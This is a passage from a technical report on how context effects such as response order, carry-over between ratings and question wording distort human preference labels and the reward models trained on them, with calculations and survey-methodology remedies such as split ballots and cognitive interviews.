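The 13.2-point shift needs a similar correction because it is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Some flips are also expected, because keeping the harsher half of any group will push borderline prompts over the threshold. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters for borderline prompts, but not that the flipped verdicts were wrong.

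### Replies to objections

One of the objections Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains nothing to recover. They also point out that standard noise models don't account for errors that lean towards lenient ratings, though that lean is uncertain for the reasons above. The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is sensible, but developers can use it only if they can tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on.

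Averaging over a large dataset reduces random inconsistencies, but it doesn't remove errors that depend systematically on the conditions of the task. The audit doesn't show how much of the inconsistency is systematic. It also doesn't settle whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the findings. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies also occur among annotators who pass attention checks. PluriHarms had three such checks among its 150 prompts, and the researchers excluded the eight people who failed any of them. These checks exclude people who never read the prompts, but someone who stops paying attention for a fifth of the prompts will still pass all three about half the time.

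Cost is another possible objection to repeated judgements. In the paper's worked example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. For an annotator who gives the same judgement 70% of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify people who answer at random but not to rank ordinary annotators.

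*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's pairwise choices for cycles, which doesn't require a second session. A cycle doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator had no preference, however.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human feedback, in response to the objection that developers now rely on it less. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets or how much the problems affect trained models.

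### Why an inconsistency doesn't reveal its cause

An annotator who rates a response 87 and later rates it 54 may have seen better responses beside it the second time. The previous item may have changed the annotator's standard, or the annotator may have been tired, reconsidered the question or moved the slider carelessly. Audits of existing data can show that the rating changed, but not why. As with position effects, finding the cause requires a randomised experiment with unchanged repeats as a baseline.

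A high consistency rate can also hide a context effect. If both sessions show response A on the left, an annotator who favours the left will choose A twice and appear to have a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also be consistent, even if the developer meant something else.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for annotators' stress but do not yet have data. They predict that annotators under strain will favour responses that immediately validate the user's feelings, and that this preference will grow as annotators see more distressing material. Public preference datasets lack the records needed to test the second prediction.

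Their planned pilot study would instead analyse the emotional style of three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. Tülu 3's training used preference ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the pilot can't directly test the effect of human annotators' stress. They say that even a positive result would not establish the cause.

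## Calculations of what context effects do to a reward model

For most context effects, a developer can use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how far a shift in judgements would move a reward model. Knowing only that judgements shifted isn't enough for this calculation, which requires an assumed size for the effect.

### Which response comes first

Suppose response A's true score is d points above response B's, and annotators add b points to whichever response they see first. The chance that they choose A is

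A shown first: logistic(d + b)

A shown second: logistic(d − b)

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Sports statisticians use the same extra term for home advantage.

If b = 0.2, annotators choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time. That lean is about as strong as the one towards the second response in the ratings that Broukhim and colleagues collected. If d = 1 as well, annotators choose A 76.9% of the time when it comes first and 69.0% when it comes second, which averages 72.9% if each order is equally common. The reward model isn't given the order, so it learns the gap that would produce 72.9%, which is ln(0.729/0.271), or about 0.99. If A always came first, the model would learn a gap of 1.2, and if A always came second, a gap of 0.8.

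Counterbalancing removes almost the whole error. The last 0.01 remains because coming first raises A's share by 3.7 points, from 73.1%, while coming second lowers it by 4.1. In general, with both orders equally common,

learned gap = d − ln[(1 + c·e^d) / (c + e^d)], where c = (e^b + e^−b)/2

When b = 0.2, the gap shrinks by at most 0.02 points, whatever the value of d. Much stronger position effects shrink it more, as the table shows for a true gap of 1.

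| Share choosing the first of two equal responses | b | A always first | Both orders equally common | A always second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.39 | −1.2 |

Partial imbalance has an intermediate effect. If A comes first 80% of the time and b is 0.2, the learned gap is 1.11. For small b, the gap changes by approximately b times the difference between the share of showings in which A came first and the share in which it came second.

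The middle column also applies when half the annotators favour the response shown first and the other half favour the one shown second by the same amount. These opposite biases cancel even if A is always shown first, but they still shrink the gap.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this shrinkage in AI judges. It shows that for nearly equal responses, balanced orders multiply the learned gap by about 1 − D², where D is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picks the first response minus the share in which it picks the second. If the judge picks the first response in 55% of equal pairs, D is 0.1 and the gap keeps 99% of its size. If it picks the first in 90%, D is 0.8 and the gap keeps 36%.

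The formula was tested by estimating each judge's position effect on one set of questions and measuring the shrinkage on another. Across 15 judges, the observed and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging didn't restore the lost sensitivity. One judge, Llama-4-Scout, kept only 54% of the sensitivity it had when the model included a term for position.

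This matters most for developers who rate their judges. One model in the study picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgements, and ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity to quality when the analysis ignored position. In three of four datasets, adding a position term changed which three judges looked least sensitive. The same algebra applies to people, so an annotator who strongly favours one side could look like a poor judge of quality. But with the small position effects found among people so far, the loss would be around 1%.

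An error in the learned gap can grow in the last stage of training, when the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal model's odds of writing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun derive this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's textbook.

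With τ = 0.5, a true gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. The counterbalanced estimate gives 7.3, but the estimate from data with A always first gives 11.0. With a weaker penalty of τ = 0.1, the extra 0.2 points alone would multiply the odds by 7.4. An uncorrected position effect can therefore greatly change what the language model writes, even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

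### What random order does to a single label

Random order protects averages over many comparisons, but each comparison still happens in one order. When A's true lead over B is smaller than b, annotators are more likely to choose A if A comes first and B if A comes second. If the true gaps between responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the more likely label depends on the order for about 16% of pairs when b = 0.2 and 31% when b = 0.4.

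The 16% overstates the damage, because these are the pairs whose responses are closest in quality. Even without a position effect, annotators would choose the better response in them at most 55% of the time. A more direct measure is the share of choices that would change if the responses swapped places and the annotator's state stayed the same, which averages about 8% over all pairs.

Even this 8% adds little to the ordinary noise. Under the same assumptions, annotators with no position effect choose the lower-scoring response in 32.5% of comparisons. When the order is random, a position effect of 0.2 raises that by about 0.1 percentage points, because it corrects nearly as many of these choices as it causes. This hardly affects a reward model that learns from thousands of similar comparisons, but a particular label may reflect the order of the responses rather than the responses themselves.

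Adding annotators doesn't help if they all see the same order. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 points but is always shown second. Each annotator then chooses B 52.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 annotators chooses B 69% of the time.

Wang and Pananjady make the same point about competitions, where a random running order is fair before the draw, but the judges then score the candidates in one particular order. They cite a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's final percentile by 2% on average. A preference dataset resembles a long series of competitions, so its averages are much more reliable than any one result.

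### Carry-over between ratings

Separate ratings are open to another distortion, because each rating may depend on the item before. A simple model is

rating = quality + a × (previous item's quality − average quality)

A positive a means assimilation and a negative a means contrast. Suppose the average quality is 60, and an annotator rates a response worth 80 right after an average one. That response gets 80, because an average response doesn't shift the next rating. The annotator next rates a response to the same prompt that is worth 78. With a = 0.1, it gains two points and also gets 80, so the ratings don't show the real difference. With a = −0.1, it loses two points and gets 76, so the difference doubles to four points.

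The effect changes if the annotator sees the weaker response first.

| Order | Learned difference, a = 0.1 | Learned difference, a = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80, then 78 | 0 | 4 |
| 78, then 80 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Averaging over both orders multiplies the true difference by 1 − a/2, so counterbalancing reduces a complete loss of the difference to a 5% shrinkage. The effect in this example is fairly strong; in the translation ratings that Mathur and colleagues analysed, the closest estimate of a was 0.03, which would shrink the difference from 2 to 1.4 when the better response came first.

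In a fully shuffled queue, carry-over acts like a small amount of extra noise. If quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and a is 0.1, the previous item adds noise with a standard deviation of two points. Readers' ratings in Broukhim and colleagues' study already had a standard deviation of about 22 points, which this noise would raise to about 22.1.

A fixed order does more harm. Suppose annotators rate an old model's response and then a new model's response to each prompt, so the two models always alternate. The old model's responses average 50 and the new model's average 70. With a = 0.1, the averages become 51 and 69, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. With a = −0.1, it grows to 22. Collecting more ratings in the same order wouldn't change either result.

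Grouping similar prompts into blocks creates a subtler problem. If a developer groups all the coding prompts together, and their responses average 75 in a dataset that averages 60 overall, a contrast effect of −0.1 lowers each coding response's score by about 1.5 points. The reduction is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change which response scores highest.

But a reward model trained directly on the ratings can fit the low scores only from the text. It may learn that code snippets lower a rating, and then score a response with a snippet below a response to the same prompt without one. This won't necessarily happen, since the model could instead learn to associate the low scores with the prompt.

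### Shifts that cancel in a pairwise comparison

When an earlier item lowers both responses by c points, a pairwise comparison removes the shift, because

(s(A) − c) − (s(B) − c) = s(A) − s(B)

An equal shift also preserves the order of ratings that a developer later turns into pairs, but the end of the scale can erase the difference between them. If ratings of 98 and 95 both shift up by five points on a scale that ends at 100, they become tied at 100.

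The cancellation also fails when context changes how heavily annotators penalize a particular fault. Suppose A is more helpful than B by 1.2 points but contains one factual mistake, for which annotators normally deduct one point. A leads by 0.2, and annotators choose it 55% of the time. After finding an invented reference in an earlier pair, they deduct 1.5 points for the mistake instead. A then trails by 0.3, and they choose it 43% of the time.

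Randomizing the order doesn't remove this effect, because the average still depends on what else is in the queue. The trained model scores A about 0.15 above B if one in ten comparisons of the two follows such a discovery, but about 0.05 below B if half of them do. How heavily the reward model penalizes a mistake therefore depends partly on how much faulty material the developer put in the queue.

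### Noise, hidden conditions and shifts that look like quality

In general, context unrelated to a response's content adds noise or shrinks the gaps between responses. If the context is correlated with a feature of the response, such as its source, its length or the topic block it appeared in, the reward model can learn the shift the context causes as if it were a difference in quality.

Random label swaps are the milder case. If a fraction f of labels is swapped, a response that annotators would choose with probability p wins with probability p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. A true reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 when 10% of labels are swapped and to 0.37 when 30% are. The better response stays ahead until half the labels are swapped.

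*Aligning to Illusions* reports a matching experiment with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. The researchers swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels before training reward models. With 10% swapped, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. One model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped, while the average difference between scores shrank steadily. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss in how strongly the model separates good responses from bad ones. With half the labels swapped, the model's scores ranked responses by length.

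Some systematic errors are also fairly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared two kinds of artificial error in graded preference labels. With systematic shifts in how the scale was used, average accuracy on a standard test was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without them. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. We can infer little from this about shifts towards one kind of response, which are a different and more serious error.

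To see why that case is serious, suppose that x is 1 for responses with some feature and 0 for the rest, and that context adds c points to every response with the feature. The difference that drives the annotator's choice is

[s(A) + c·x(A)] − [s(B) + c·x(B)]

The reward model takes the text as its input, so it can fit s + c·x exactly. If a new model's responses always appear on the right and annotators favour the right by 0.2 points, the reward model adds 0.2 points to any response written in the new model's style. If they appear on the right three times out of four, it adds about 0.1.

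Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't separate this bias from the true score. Moving any amount from the bias c to the true score s of every response with the feature leaves the sum s + c·x unchanged, along with the probability of every choice. An annotator who overvalues long responses would therefore produce the same data as one who correctly judges the long responses to be better. Across 48 sets of comparisons by AI judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no further information about how to divide the sum.

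A position effect is easier to separate than a length effect because the same response can appear in either position. If the software randomises and records the order, an analyst can estimate b and remove it. A response's length is normally fixed, so the analyst needs extra data, such as a few trusted judgements or two versions of the same content, one short and one padded. Xu and colleagues were able to measure the effect of padding with such pairs.

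Without that extra evidence, a correction for length has to assume that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that the correction began to hurt once the correlation between quality and the feature being corrected for reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Even with a simulated judge that had no bias, the correction lowered the share of the best items found from 86% to 79%.

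*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies this kind of adjustment to human votes on Compar:IA, a French site where people compare two models' responses. Its Bradley-Terry model includes a score for each language model and terms for the differences in length and formatting between the responses. Because the same language model writes both long and short responses, the data can show how length is associated with votes, but not whether people voted for length itself or for the extra content that usually comes with it.

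More data make a confounded estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. Liu and colleagues simulated judges with several biases and made the order of the responses depend on their length. They then fitted a model that omitted the biases and calculated 95% confidence intervals. With 1,000 judgements, the intervals contained the true win probability 55.3% of the time. With 10,000, they contained it only 36.3% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

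Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a reward model to learn the effects of annotators' stress, because people who share working conditions may favor the same kinds of response to the same kinds of prompt. If, hypothetically, stress raised the share of annotators choosing a comforting response from 50% to 60%, the reward model would learn to score that response 0.41 points above the alternative.

Context can also distort a ranking when it varies at random, if the shifts are large and uneven. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". They prove that ordinary training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by how often it would beat the others, averaged over the hidden conditions. The resulting ranking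 can differ from one based on average scores.

Suppose that in 60% of sessions annotators are relaxed and A leads by two points, while in the other 40% they are checking facts and B leads by four. Averaged over sessions, B's score is 0.4 points higher. But annotators choose A 88% of the time in the relaxed sessions and 2% of the time in the others, which makes 54% overall. The reward model therefore puts A ahead by 0.14 points, because the choices don't record that B's lead was larger. These shifts are far larger than the measured position effects, so the example applies better to changes in what annotators are looking for.

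Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, the range was wide when the two aims conflicted. A wide range can indicate a hidden condition, but it doesn't identify the condition. The method also can't detect a context that was the same in every comparison.

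### Context in a model of labelling error

Developers who want to keep these shifts apart from honest disagreement need a model of where labels come from. In the basic model of Chew and colleagues, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on

true value of item j + difficulty of item j + habits of annotator i + situational noise

For yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic curve turns this sum into the probability of a correct label. The version for subjective tasks adds a personal value for each annotator to the shared value.

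Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first. The annotators also explained their labels, and two months later they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. This isn't preference data, but few datasets contain repeated judgements by the same people.

The researchers treated the consensus as the truth and estimated how much items, annotators and occasions each changed the odds of an error. A typical label had an 18% chance of being wrong. That chance rose to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone, and about 21% for an occasion one standard deviation worse. The estimate for occasions rests on only two rounds with different tasks, so it isn't a clean measure of changing mood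 or attention.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, a rise in probability from roughly 6% to 35%. But the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the annotators' own disagreements, so a strong association was likely. When they counted a label as wrong only if the annotator later rejected it, differences between items almost vanished and differences between annotators became large. There were only four annotators, so one unusually self-critical person could account for much of that change.

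Chew and colleagues leave order effects to future work. One way to add them is to divide situational noise into a part caused by the arrangement and a part that is truly random. For a pairwise comparison, the sum that determines the choice becomes

difference in shared value + difference in personal value + effect of the arrangement + random noise

An annotator's general generosity cancels out when they compare two responses. With three labels per pair, a position effect of b = 0.2 and a separate random order for each annotator, the average position effect has a standard deviation of about 0.12. If all annotators see the same order, the effect stays at 0.2 and becomes part of the estimated difference in shared value. The model can separate the position effect from that difference only if the order varied and the data include it.

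### Training that discounts suspect judgements

Instead of estimating a shift, a developer can give less influence to judgements that probably contain one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a reliability parameter, β, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = logistic(β × (s(A) − s(B)))

With β = 1, this is the ordinary formula. With β near zero, the choice is close to a coin toss and says little about the scores. Developers normally use one β for the whole dataset. Horter and colleagues give each choice its own value,

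β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

The method takes into account the chosen response as well as the question, so if a question can lead people into a fallacy and an annotator avoids it, that annotator's choice keeps its full influence.

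Training reverses a biased majority if the number of correct choices times their β exceeds the number of biased choices times theirs. If three annotators choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer, the β of a biased choice must be less than a third of the β of a correct one. The example meets this condition, since 1 × 0.95 is well above 3 × 0.05. Using the same β for every choice can't change which answer wins, because it multiplies both sides equally.

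Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and, without using annotators, labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

On the larger set of about 29,000 questions, the language model trained with the adjusted method chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained with a fixed β scored about 1.8%. When only half the labels were biased, the adjusted method scored 82.7% and the fixed one 47.9%. When five in six were biased, they scored 53.5% and 1.8%. On the smaller set, the adjusted model scored 49.2% and the fixed ones around 9% or 10%, but the test had just 21 questions, and the adjusted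 model's 8.3-point gain over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

The collapse of the fixed versions is expected from the design, since a model that fits mostly biased labels should give biased answers. Better evidence for the method is that its success closely tracked the AI judge's ability to recognise each bias. Compared with ordinary training, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

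Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its estimates for those. They chose the values of θ and k that best separated correct answers from biased ones. Preference data seldom come with correct answers, so a developer would have to find another way to make these choices.

The method isn't suited to most of the context effects in preference data either. The judge reads the prompt, the responses and the choice, which may be enough to recognise a fallacy in the text but don't show which response came first, what the annotator had just read, or how long the session had lasted. If a developer has recorded the order, a position term can use it directly, without an AI guessing which choices are biased. Without that record, the judge could only discount choices whose content it finds suspicious, and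 the reward model would move towards the judge's own preferences.

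## Which survey remedies carry over to preference collection

Developers can rarely correct a context effect after collection ends, because most preference datasets lack the records needed to do so. Survey researchers try to prevent context effects, or at least make them measurable, while collecting answers. Some of their methods need only a software change, while others take weeks of work or thousands of extra judgements.

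### What to randomise

Survey software can shuffle questions or answer options separately for each respondent. Context still influences people, but shuffling makes that influence unrelated to the content, which protects averages over many judgements.

An experiment with tweets suggests how much a fixed order can matter. For *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 1,007 people each label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. According to their slides on the results, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), people labelled the same moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. This is an 18-point contrast effect, but the slides describe the result as preliminary and give no margin of error.

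Preference-collection software should randomise which side each response appears on for every judgement and record the placement. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a study of how people read chatbot responses. They paid 300 people to compare ten pairs each, shown side by side, and found no significant preference for either side. The roughly 2,900 usable choices make it unlikely that either side's true share was above about 52%. A position effect of 0.2 points on the reward scale, the size used in the calculations above, would have given the favoured side about 54%.

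This is some of the best evidence so far on side-by-side comparisons, and it fits the idea that readers who can glance back and forth are less affected by order. But the text was blurred until readers moved the mouse over it, which slowed them down and may have made them more careful than usual.

The sequence of pairs also needs a separate shuffle for each annotator, so that they don't all share the same sequence effects.

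Randomising the sides prevents one model's responses from always appearing on the right, but annotators may also judge different models at different times. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes contracts that deliver data in weekly batches, with responses that ideally come from the latest version of the model. Annotators have therefore had the most practice when they judge the newest version. Developers could repeat some pairs from the first batch in every later one. If judgements of those pairs drift, the annotators have changed, and the developer shouldn't attribute the whole shift in preferences between batches to the new model.

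### Where random order conflicts with practice

In active learning, an algorithm picks the items that annotators label next, often those on which the current model is least certain. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) call random order incompatible with active learning in their position paper comparing labelling with surveys, *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. They knew of no research that weighed the value of informative items to the model against the effect of item order on annotators.

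A partial solution is to let the algorithm choose a whole batch and then shuffle it separately for each annotator, though the algorithm then can't use each new label to choose the next pair. Shuffling also doesn't change which pairs are in the batch, so annotators may adjust their standards if many of the pairs are hard to judge. To show whether this happens, researchers could add some randomly chosen pairs to the batch and compare their labels with those other annotators give the same pairs in an ordinary queue.

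Live conversations are harder to randomise. When annotators choose a response at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the one they chose. The software can randomise which side each response appears on, but it can't shuffle the turns, because each turn depends on earlier choices. If an annotator picks the left-hand response only because of its position, that choice may change what they read for the next five turns.

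The open preference dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) avoids part of this problem by collecting preferences only on the last response. Pairs from live conversations could also be stored and judged later by other people, in random order. These people wouldn't know exactly what the original user wanted, but they would have less reason to favour a response for agreeing with the user. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses to it.

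### Designing a split ballot for a preference task

The tweet experiments show that split ballots work on labelling tasks. For choices between chatbot responses, the question itself is a natural thing to test. De Langis and colleagues asked which response was more helpful, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked which one the participant would prefer to receive. A response can be helpful without being what someone wants to read, so a difference in results wouldn't necessarily be a framing effect. But a difference would still mean that developers shouldn't pool data from the two questions.

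To compare them, a developer would randomly assign annotators to one question or the other and give both groups the same pairs, with random sides and separate shuffles. The developer also has to choose an outcome in advance, such as how often annotators pick the longer response. Suppose that share is 50% with one question and 53% with the other. The number of judgements needed to detect the shift is

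judgements per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice that splits 50/50, and the 0.03 is the three-percentage-point shift to be detected. Detecting a one-point shift would take a sample nine times as large.

This formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but an annotator who likes long answers will tend to pick them repeatedly. If each annotator makes m judgements and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 judgements per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and each version needs about 15,000 judgements.

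| Judgements per annotator | Annotators per version | Judgements per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 632 | 6,320 |
| 20 | 425 | 8,500 |
| 50 | 301 | 15,040 |

The right correlation for preference data is uncertain. In the 2022 tweet experiment, annotators accounted for 3% of the variation in labels. A correlation of 0.03 would reduce the figure in the last row to about 10,800 judgements, so 0.05 is slightly cautious.

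Recruiting more people for less work each is cheaper here. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. At that rate, testing two versions would cost about $3,800 in pay with ten pairs per person and up to $9,000 with 50. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, so either test would add less than 2% to the cost of such a contract. But doctors or programmers would charge far more than crowdworkers.

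The best time for such a test may be the first weeks of a contract, when developers are still calibrating the task and expect to throw out a larger share of the data.

### Why order is cheaper to test than wording

A test of order can use the same annotators for both versions, because each person can see some pairs in one order and some in the other. Anyone who likes long answers likes them in both orders, so that preference cancels out of the comparison. The number of judgements becomes

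judgements per order = 4,360 × (1 − ρ) ≈ 4,140

The whole test then takes about 8,300 judgements instead of 30,000. Showing each pair in both orders, with different annotators judging each order, also cancels differences between pairs. That would lower the total to roughly 6,800, given the spread of quality gaps assumed in the earlier calculations.

The saving is smaller if annotators differ in which side they favour, because those differences don't cancel out. A developer who suspects this should recruit more annotators rather than collect more judgements from each. Otherwise the test takes little extra work, since any project that randomises and records the sides already has the data.

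Question wording is different because annotators can see it. Someone who has spent an hour deciding which response is more helpful will probably carry that standard into the next question. A developer could switch the question halfway through and reverse the order for half the annotators, but would then have to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having seen the other wording first.

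### Can AI annotators test the versions first?

It would be much quicker to try several versions of the instrument on AI annotators and run only the most promising ones on people. This works only if AI annotators respond to changes in the instrument roughly as people do.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. They had seven AI models label the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used in their experiment on five screen versions. Each model labelled the tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

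A model's labels had a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 when nothing changed between runs, but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Reiter and colleagues call variation due to the choice of model and design "instrument uncertainty", and point out that repeating a single design can't reveal it.

The AI models were more sensitive to design than people were. Across comparable designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for the AI models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is approximate because the AI models and people weren't given identical designs.

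For a pilot, the direction of each effect matters more than its size. Asking about both labels together lowered people's use of "offensive" by 6.0 points but raised the AI models' use of it by 2.7 points. A developer who had relied on the AI models would have expected people to use the label more often.

Those figures make the contrast between people and AI models look clearer than it is. The models' 2.7-point increase comes from designs that asked about offensive language first, but the human screen listed hate speech first. With hate speech first, the models' increase was only 1.1 points. The models also differed so much that neither average increase was clearly above zero once the analysis allowed for variation between them, and one or two of the seven may well have moved in the same direction as people.

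The tasks also differed in that people could tick one box and move on, while the AI models had to write an answer for each label. An AI annotator that reads everything and fills in every field can't show where a tired person will stop.

*Aligning to Illusions* also found that people failed to report 91% of swaps, in which researchers presented a response the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. When the researchers falsely told 15 AI models that they had chosen the other response, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, mainly because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. A pilot with those nine models would have suggested that human annotators nearly always notice a swap.

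AI annotators can still be useful for testing the software and the analysis, and they may find contradictions in the instructions. But the evidence gives no reason to trust them to predict how far, or in which direction, a new version will move people's choices.

### How cognitive interviewing works

A split ballot shows that two versions of a question produce different answers, but not how people understood each version. Researchers study that with cognitive interviews, asking a few people, one at a time, what they took the question to mean and how they reached their answers.

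In the think-aloud version, people say whatever goes through their minds as they answer, or recall their thoughts afterwards. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* traces the method to work by Ericsson and Simon in 1984. They wanted people to report their thoughts without explaining or justifying them, because explaining could change the thinking.

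In the probing version, the interviewer asks follow-up questions. *What do you think it means?*, a guide for health researchers, groups its example probes by the steps of answering a question, starting with comprehension. Interviewers can ask people to define a term, put the question in their own words, or explain a pause. *Evaluating Survey Questions*, a comparison of testing methods, cites researchers who argue that probes have largely replaced think-aloud.

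"Helpful" is an obvious word to test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Repeating items doesn't reveal this difference.

A short protocol for the word might look like this:

1. Recruit 15 to 20 people from the pool that will do the real work, including some who speak English as a second language if the pool does.
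2. Let each person practise thinking aloud on an unrelated choice, such as which of two recipes to cook.
3. Show a message from someone who has failed a driving test for the third time and feels stupid. Prepare one response that explains common mistakes, one that comforts the person and one that sets out a practice plan.
4. Present these as three pairs, so that every meaning of "helpful" competes with every other. Ask which response is more helpful, and say nothing during the choice except "please keep talking".
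5. After each choice, ask: "What was the question asking you to decide?", "Helpful to whom, and for what?", "What was good about the other response?" and "How did you decide how much better yours was?"
6. Have two researchers separately record which meaning each person used for each pair. Where people differ, rewrite the instructions and repeat the interviews with new people.

The three pairs matter because people can give a textbook definition of "helpful" and then choose by a different standard. If someone says it means "useful information" but picks the comforting response twice, their choices show a standard that their definition left out.

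### How far to trust the interviews

Researchers seldom analyse cognitive interviews formally. According to *Evaluating Survey Questions*, experienced staff usually draw conclusions from their impressions of what people said. *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* lists other criticisms, including small samples, artificial conditions and room for the interviewer's own views. Having two researchers record the meanings separately addresses only the last criticism, but it also shows how often they disagree.

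Small rounds of interviews miss problems, and larger rounds keep finding new ones, some of them serious. Suppose one annotator in five misreads an instruction, and interviewing such an annotator exposes the misreading half the time. Each interview then has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance of finding it at least once is 41% with five interviews, 79% with 15, and 96% with 30. Interviews can show that a misunderstanding exists, but finding none in five interviews is only weak evidence that none exists.

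Annotation teams already do something close to probing after the fact. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends a short pilot in which testers label the same items without consulting one another. The project manager then asks those who disagreed how they had interpreted the guidelines. This takes little effort because the disagreements show which items to ask about.

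Cognitive interviews that cover only the disagreements in a pilot overlook annotators who agree for different reasons. Two annotators may both choose a response with a practice plan, one because it is detailed and the other because it sounds encouraging. They will disagree on later pairs that the pilot didn't include. Interviews about agreements as well as disagreements would catch some of these cases. No published experiment appears to have tested whether cognitive interviews improve preference data or the reward models trained on them.

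Fifteen hour-long interviews and their analysis probably take one researcher a week or two. The work is most worthwhile for a broad term such as "helpful" that will appear on every screen.

### Why interviews miss order effects

People can usually say what they think a word means, but they are much worse at saying what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and they gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist.

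The choice-blindness test found the same habit in comparisons of chatbot responses. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The researchers then presented the other answer as the participant's choice, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors. An interviewer asking for reasons would have heard a sensible account of a choice the participant never made.

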